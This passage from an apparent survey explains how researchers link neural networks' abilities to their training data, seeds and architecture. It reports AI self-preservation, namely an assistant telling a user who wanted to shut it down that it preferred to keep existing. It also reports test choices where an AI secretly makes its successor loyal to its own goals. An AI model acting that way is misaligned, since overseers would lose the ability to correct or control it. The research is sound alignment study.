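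In this set-up, in-context learning required both the data and the architecture, so it makes little sense to ask which one really causes it. The search didn't find a recurrent network that learned in context, but one might still exist. Because the experiment used handwritten characters, it shows that statistics like those of language *can* produce in-context learning in a transformer, but not that they did so in a particular language model.

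### A rare construction and its relatives

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) changed real text to find out whether a model learns phrases like "a beautiful five days" by memorising examples or by generalising from other parts of English. Such phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun.

Their training text had about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. A search found the construction in 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances. They trained small transformers with and without these utterances, using three seeds for each version. To keep the number of tokens equal, they replaced whatever they removed with other text from the same collection. The test used 2,027 new examples. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", above each of four corrupted versions,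 such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing on each comparison would give a pass rate of 6.25%.

Models trained on all the text scored about 70%, and models that had never seen the construction scored 47%. Examples therefore helped but weren't necessary for doing far better than chance. The search might have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested what effect a few would have. Replacing 300 of the examples with a scrambled version of the construction barely changed the results.

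They then removed the construction along with other text that might be related to it. One group was phrases like "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun. Another included sentences like "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural measurement as a single thing. Removing related text of this kind made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look at least as similar to the construction, but removing them had almost no effect. Removing much more text at random also had almost no effect, so the loss of text could not explain the result.

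The related constructions mattered less when the models had also seen the construction itself. Either source of evidence could partly make up for the lack of the other. This makes negative results harder to interpret, because an ingredient can appear to have no effect when another ingredient compensates for its removal.

### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn human languages no more easily than languages no human could learn. If so, their success with English would tell us little about how people learn it. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering English text in several ways and training the language model GPT-2 small on each version with five random seeds.

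Some versions shuffled the tokens of each sentence and others reversed them. The subtlest replaced verb endings with a marker placed four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb. No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words this way. In the control version, the marker came right after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the next token about as well as someone choosing at random among 20 equally likely options. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity of all the word orders. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles that used one fixed order for all sentences of the same length. Reversed sentences and the counting rule were only slightly harder than their controls. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 learns some languages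 better than others. They suggest that it favours languages in which words that help to predict one another are close together. Consistent with this, shuffling tokens within small windows raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the difficult languages were simply random or more complex. They are clearly right about the random shuffles. Ten different words can come in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them can add up to 21.8 bits that no learner could predict. But anyone who knew the rule for a fixed shuffle could undo it. A perfect learner would therefore find those languages exactly as predictable as English, so the extra difficulty reveals something about GPT-2. However, GPT-2 has to discover a separate order for each sentence length from the same amount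 of text, and most learners would probably struggle with that. The result counts against the claim that language models learn everything equally well, but it is poor evidence that they share a specifically human bias.

The counting rule seems a fairer test, but Hunter (2024) points out in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that it makes the wrong contrast. Linguists observe that human grammars use phrases, not word counts, to place words at a distance from each other. The experiment placed one marker four words away from the verb and the other next to it, so distance and counting changed together. Hunter proposes comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object. "He clean the bookshelf with glee" would become "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" under the phrase rule and "He clean the bookshelf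 with glee S" under the counting rule. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also objects that nobody has compared the models' difficulties with those of people.

Attempts to repeat the result in other languages have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages with three seeds each. Each real language was easier for the model than its own altered versions, apart from one near-tie in Italian. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three, so difficulty alone doesn't separate possible languages from impossible ones.

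In contrast, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that the real language was easier to learn than an altered version in only 28 of 54 comparisons across nine languages, about what chance would give. They used a different tokenization method, amount of text and learning-rate schedule. They acknowledge that these choices could have affected the outcome but argue, reasonably, that a finding about learnability shouldn't be so fragile. However, their count gives large and small alterations the same weight, and one of the six alterations only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. Their total computing time also suggests a single training run per language version, so some of the close results may be due to the random seed.

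Larger models give a different picture again. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained several models on altered English and measured how far each alteration raised perplexity:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
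| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to size, which they think lets models rely more on meaning and less on word order. But the Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than GPT-2, before they saw any altered English, so they differed from GPT-2 in both size and previous training. The Qwen models all had the same amount of previous training, and among them the gap for fixed shuffles stayed about the same from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only at 14 billion. Size alone therefore probably explains less than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests.

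### Filtering and adding text in larger models

The same method can test where a model's dispositions come from. The internet has many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will behave the same way. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

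The models answered 4,174 questions that each put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. Some questions came from articles and similar sources, and others came from textbooks. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, described AI systems in situations like those in the article questions. None matched the textbook questions, so those questions tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

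| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both models received the same amount of added text in the same kinds of documents, and the main difference was how the AI systems in those documents behaved. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, including stories about hostile non-human beings in general, and the team replaced that text with repeats of other documents.

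Tice and colleagues trained only one model per row, and their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different seeds. The seed is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but it might explain the rise from 45% to 51%, especially as that rise disappeared on the textbook questions.

All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unaltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good behaviour. The model trained on stories of misbehaviour, however, ended up better than the unaltered one, so the effect of the stories depended on the training that followed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

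Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the team didn't repeat them. Retraining to test each document separately would be infeasible, and Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of this test require hundreds of retrained models. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate a document's effect without retraining. Occasionally a mistake in a production run changes one ingredient and gives developers an unplanned comparison.

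Most of these experiments use small models because of the cost, and the same change may have a larger or smaller effect in a large model. Jia and colleagues found that most of the alterations to English mattered less in larger models. But when Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in scale, the filter became more effective with scale. In the largest models, it slowed learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

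### Inspecting the retrained networks

Even a well-controlled comparison shows only that an ingredient mattered, not what changed inside the network. For example, distorting the colours in training photographs might lead a network to develop better detectors for outlines, or it might lead the network to give more weight to detectors it would have had anyway.

Researchers can investigate this by combining retraining with inspection. Hermann and colleagues froze two networks with a texture bias and trained simple classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture of an image from the activity in the networks' layers. In the part of AlexNet that scans the image with filters, the classifiers identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time; guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy for shape fell in the later layers that produce the answer. So the network represented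 shape, but its final layers made little use of it. To find out what distorting the colours does, researchers would have to repeat this test on networks trained with and without the distortion.

Kallini and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the languages that move the verb marker. They took pairs of sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. While the model processed the singular version, they replaced its activity at one layer and one position with the activity from the plural version. If the model then predicted the plural marker, that position must have carried the information about number.

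The swap worked at the subject of the sentence in the first few layers, and at the last token before the marker after about the third layer. This was true of models trained on the counting rules and on the control language, but the control models reached nearly perfect accuracy sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. Changing the data therefore delayed this part of the mechanism without replacing it. Perplexity alone could not have distinguished this delay from a different mechanism that worked less well. The swaps show where the information about number goes, but not how the model counts four words.

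## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Retraining a large language model to test each document's effect would cost too much, so researchers try to calculate the effect from a model they already have or infer it from many small models.

### Influence functions

An influence function replaces the removal of an example with a tiny change in how much that example counts. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation, which goes roughly like this:

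1. Training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. At that minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero.
2. Now add ε times the loss on one training example, where ε is a very small number. The minimum moves slightly, by Δθ.
3. The total slope must be zero at the new minimum too. Moving the weights by Δθ changes the slope of the average loss by HΔθ, where H, the Hessian, records the curvature of the loss. So HΔθ + ε∇L(train) = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(train).
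4. The loss on a test example changes by its own slope times Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the training example on the test example:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, which cancels its share of the average.

With a single weight, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature. Suppose the error on an example with the value z is (w − z)², and the 1,000 training examples have an average value of 4, so training ends at w = 4. Of these examples, 200 have the value 10. The test example has the value 5, so its error is 1. The slope is 2(4 − 5) = −2 for the test example and 2(4 − 10) = −12 for a training example with the value 10, and the curvature is 2. The influence is therefore −(−2)(−12)/2 = −12. Removing one training example with the value 10 should raise the test error by about 12/1,000, or 0.012, and removing several should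 raise it by about 0.012 for each one removed.

| Number of 10s removed | Predicted rise in test error | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 2.40 | 5.25 |

The estimate is very accurate for removing one example, slightly low for 1% of the data, and less than half the true value for 20%. It falls short because each removal leaves fewer examples to constrain w, and the test error rises more steeply the further w moves from 5.

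H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore have to approximate it. The crudest method ignores curvature and compares the gradients of the training and test examples. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which estimates the curvature of each layer separately. Once they had multiplied the test gradient by the approximate H⁻¹, they could reuse the result for every training passage, which is why the method takes much less computation than retraining.

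A worse problem is that neural networks don't meet the assumptions of the first step, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima anyway. With the objective (w² − 9)² from the first section, the formula can describe a small shift around 3, but it can't show that different data would have sent the weight to −3. Grosse and colleagues accept that they are estimating something narrower, which is how the trained weights would shift to fit an example better if they had to stay close to their current values. They expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which is much of what a genetic explanation is supposed to cover.

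### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoided the curvature problem by retraining in bulk. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Then, for each photograph they wanted to explain, they fitted a linear formula to the results:

predicted margin = b + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ₅₀₀₀₀s₅₀₀₀₀

sᵢ is 1 if training photograph i was in the half and 0 if it wasn't, and the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label. The fit also penalised the absolute values of the θs, as in sparse coding, on the assumption that most training photographs don't matter for any given prediction.

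The formula takes no account of what the photographs show and just adds up their separate effects. Its predictions for new random halves still had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 training photographs chosen using the formulas (0.4% of the data) was enough to make networks get the answer wrong.

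Training hundreds of thousands of networks was feasible because each took 17 seconds on one A100 chip, but nobody can train that many large language models. A datamodel also predicts what a training recipe produces on average, so we can't use it to explain why one particular network differs from others trained on the same data.

### Influence in language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion weights. In one test case, an AI assistant told a user who wanted to shut it down that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a ship's crew to stay, and another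 described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models seem to generalise more from themes and less from wording.

Influence was uneven but spread over many passages. In the eight cases plotted, no single passage could have multiplied the probability of the reply by more than about 2.7, which suggests that the model had not memorised its replies from a handful of sources. Surprisingly, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

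These results concern models before the further training that turns them into assistants, so they help explain how such a reply became possible more than why the finished assistant gave it. The team also checked its estimates against the narrower quantity described above rather than by retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

To check a method, researchers can remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got close to 1 by calculating the influence exactly. They fixed the random seed and the order of the data, then worked backwards through the whole training run. For each step, they calculated how giving an example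 more weight would have changed the network, and how that change would have affected the final loss.

In tests that removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for the further training of Gemma-2B, a language model. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. But MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the model does, and the training procedure must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights have fairly regular effects.

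An exact derivative is not enough to explain a whole training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they worked backwards through a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity they were tracking grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, enough to multiply it by more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlations with retraining were only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

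For larger models, a check that takes less compute is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and see whether the behaviour disappears. In DATE-LM, a benchmark of such tests, Jiao and colleagues trained models on false statements, such as one that placed an Italian cheese in Canada. They selected questions to which the models consistently gave the false answer, removed the ten top-ranked training examples for each altered name, and retrained.

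| Method of ranking | False answers left, Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similar internal activity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Similar gradients | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Influence with EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | too costly |

Gradient methods did best here, and the elaborate treatment of curvature didn't help, but no method was best on every task. When the team looked for unsafe training examples, adding harmless refusals in a similar style made the gradient methods much less accurate but hardly affected the best ordinary safety classifiers.

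On an older set of facts, word matching found 87% of the training sentences that supported a fact for the 8-billion-weight model, while a gradient method called LESS found only 4%. Yet removing the examples LESS ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy more. When Jiao and colleagues removed LESS's top ten examples and retrained the model, it gave the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 39% when they removed word matching's top ten. The sentences that state a fact are apparently not always the ones the model's answer depends on.

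That complicates the results of *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026). They trained models with and without sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, and looked at cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", the highest figure was 30%, but many of the other sentences were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

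The results were worse for facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences that mention only one may be indirect evidence, like the related constructions that helped models learn "a beautiful five days". Others are probably errors. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked high, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a step in their method that favours short texts. Distinguishing indirect evidence from errors would require retraining the models without the sentences that mention only one.

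Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the methods miss relevant documents partly because many documents can teach the same fact. They taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one common method found fell from about 90% to under 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

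Part of the problem is the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor, so the words the model has learned best barely affect the estimate. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its few highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also improved the results of actual retraining on another benchmark, so at least part of the earlier failure came from how influence was measured.

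### Susceptibilities

The methods described so far connect training data to a model's outputs. Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead measure how a component inside the network, such as a layer, would respond to a small change in the mix of training data.

The calculation starts from the trained weights and samples many slightly different settings of them, with low-loss settings more likely. For each sample, the researcher records φ, the rise in loss that comes from moving the component's own weights, and ΔL, the loss on the altered data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is

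χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose settings with a high φ tend to do relatively well on the altered data, so that ΔL is low. Altering the data would make those settings more likely and raise the average φ. In this case the covariance is negative and χ is positive, so the new data would make the component more complex, meaning that its weights would have to be set more precisely. The method estimates this effect from the natural variation around the trained weights instead of retraining the network.

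*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended this to learning from reward. It replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets, and changed how often each starting position occurs. The agent was a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

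Early in training, the components responded mostly to starting positions with the mouse below or to the right of the cheese, as it is when the cheese is in the top-left corner. Responses to other positions appeared later. Near the end of training, all the responses shrank even though the mouse's behaviour had almost stopped changing, so the network was apparently still becoming simpler internally. As a check, the team tried to push the agent off course by altering its internal activity. The directions that susceptibilities had identified were on average harder to disrupt. This is encouraging, but the network had only six components and a task that people fully understand.

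### When effects do not add up

Influence functions and susceptibilities assume that a change in the data is small enough for the response to be linear. Datamodels allow large changes but add up a separate effect for each example. These assumptions can fail when just two documents teach the same fact. Suppose a model learns the fact (a score of 1) if its data include document A, document B or both, and otherwise doesn't (a score of 0).

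| Removed from the full data | Actual drop | Drop predicted by adding up single removals | Drop predicted by a datamodel fitted on random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Testing one document at a time would make it seem that neither matters. The datamodel correctly predicts the effect of removing both documents, but it assigns each one an effect that removing it alone doesn't have. If the model needed both documents, removing either one would lose a full point, and adding the two losses would overstate the effect of removing both.

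Real networks show the same limits. MAGIC's predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Since the derivative was exact, the error came from treating a curved response as a straight line. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that training data with little effect alone can have a large effect in combination with other data.

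Lee and colleagues compared scores for individual blocks of text with the effect of removing a whole kind of data. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Although their average score was close to zero, the model solved none of 200 test problems when the team removed them and continued training, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lacked practice with the format as well as the arithmetic. The ranking of individual blocks had almost no correlation with the ranking in runs that used another seed, batch size or learning rule, but worked examples were again over-represented at both extremes.

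An influence score can therefore replace retraining for estimating what a small removal would have done to one particular run, over a stretch of training where someone has checked the scores. For questions about a training recipe, scores for kinds of data are more trustworthy than scores for single documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of these methods is explanation, since the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. For large models, the methods are probably most useful for suggesting explanations that are worth the cost of a retraining experiment. Finding out whether a model would have had an ability at all without some kind of data still requires retraining.

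## Running the same recipe again

The simplest retraining experiment changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A property that the training code and data explain should appear again whatever the seed. If it appears with only some seeds, the code and data explain at most how common it is.

Two runs can agree in accuracy on ordinary test questions, in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and in internal mechanism. Accuracy is the easiest to check, but it is a poor guide to the other two.

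### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 separate copies of it to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

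On new examples like their training data, the 100 networks were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been unrelated, two networks this accurate would have agreed only about 72% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In each pair below, the first sentence does not imply the second, but a network that takes the shortcut will answer that it does. A network that guessed would be right half the time.

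| Sentence pair | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

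All 100 networks failed on passive sentences like those in the last row, so something they had in common must explain that failure. It could be the task's training data or the BERT weights they all started from. Most networks also did worse than guessing when the subject and object were swapped, as in the first row. What the networks had in common explains that result, but not why one scored 66% and another scored zero. A researcher who had trained only one network could have concluded either that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects or that it doesn't, depending on the network.

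The difference is also visible in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 networks, in which those that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that many such solutions fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. They expect a stronger inductive bias or more varied training sentences to narrow the spread, and think retraining BERT itself each time might widen it.

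Some of the variation in ordinary accuracy, however, only reflects which questions are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a set of paraphrases. For the smaller size, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. With unlimited test questions, it would have been about 0.21, so most of the runs that seemed best had been lucky with the particular questions. For the larger size, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the seed made a real difference even to ordinary accuracy.

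### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the flaw comes from the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate network possible would use them, and networks trained with different seeds should share the flaw. When a procedure is underspecified, the data also allow a good solution, but nothing in the training favours it over the bad ones.

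D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained networks that differed only in something arbitrary, such as the seed, and gave them stress tests, which probe a particular weakness. In every field, networks with the same accuracy on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests. Engineers often choose a learning rate schedule because it makes training run smoothly, but like the seed, that choice can change how the network behaves in use without changing its test score.

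Comparing seeds gives researchers a way to sort flaws. If every seed produces the flaw, they should look for its cause in the data, the objective or the architecture. If only some seeds do, it is more useful to ask what would make the flaw rarer. Weight decay had this effect in the invented experiment with receipts, but nobody could use that fact to work out what a particular network had learned.

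### Fifty language models

The BERT experiment repeated only the last stage of training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated all of it for *PolyPythias* (2025), with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the models trained on the same collection of English documents, with the same code and settings.

At a given size, the models reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Simple classifiers could also identify linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people, about equally well from each model's internal activity. Gender bias scores varied more, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute that to unreliable tests.

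The models agreed much less on individual answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The recipe predicted the score much better than it predicted the individual answers, though these are small models that often have to guess, and larger ones would probably agree more.

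Two of the ten largest models performed clearly worse than the rest. Their loss jumped during training, and their accuracy fell with it. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before that, but the team could not reliably forecast a run's final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. All ten runs used the same code, settings and document collection.

### Two ways to add on a clock

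Two networks can answer every possible question correctly and still compute the answers differently. Morwani and colleagues derived why networks trained on modular addition represent numbers with sines and cosines, but their theorem left open how a network uses these functions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found two algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Both start by arranging the numbers in a circle.

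The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. To add angles using their coordinates, the network has to multiply, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can multiply using attention, which weighs positions by their content.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

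This method has a weak spot. The midpoint between 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. In general, the Pizza algorithm multiplies the Clock's score for each answer by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

where k is again the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, this factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and zero for 5 and 11. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, and with three circles it was right 91.4% of the time.

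"The Clock and the Pizza" tests what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying the mix of normal attention and constant attention, which doesn't depend on the content. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the Clock. This is a successful genetic explanation of a mechanism, because the Clock needs multiplication and networks tend to learn it when the architecture makes multiplying easy.

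The explanation doesn't cover every network. Some may combine the two algorithms. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues report that the algorithm can also differ between seeds. However, the runs in their main experiments also differed in attention or width, so these percentages don't measure how often the seed alone changes the algorithm.

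It is also unclear whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups together identify the right one. The two networks therefore combine partial information in the same way but calculate each piece differently. Whether the recipe determined the algorithm depends on whether "algorithm" refers to how the pieces are combined or how each one is calculated.

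### Convergence between networks

If we swap two units in a layer along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. The fifth unit in one run therefore has no special relation to the fifth unit in another, and researchers who want to compare two networks unit by unit have to search for matching pairs. Li and colleagues did this in 2015, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites their work as early evidence that networks with different starting weights often develop similar features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five language models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of units consistently had a counterpart that was active on the same inputs. Most individual units therefore seem to be specific to one run, though the information they carry may be shared across runs.

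*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that whole representations are converging on one shared model of reality, even when networks are trained with different objectives, on different data, or on images instead of text. If this is right, the details of the recipe explain little about how a very capable network represents the world, because any successful recipe would produce the same representation. The paper bases its argument partly on Cao and Yamins' contravariance principle, that the more a network has to do, the fewer solutions remain.

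Their evidence comes from counting shared neighbours in a set of captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike.

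Critics have questioned the size of the effect and the way it was measured. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original comparison used only 1,024 images, so there were often no close neighbours to find. In their version of the test, an image and its caption shared 13.5% of their neighbours, but this fell to 0.8% when they raised the number of images to 15 million. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models of text and images agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

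Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more chance similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and subtracted the similarity that remained. This lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and the similarity of overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They propose that networks converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

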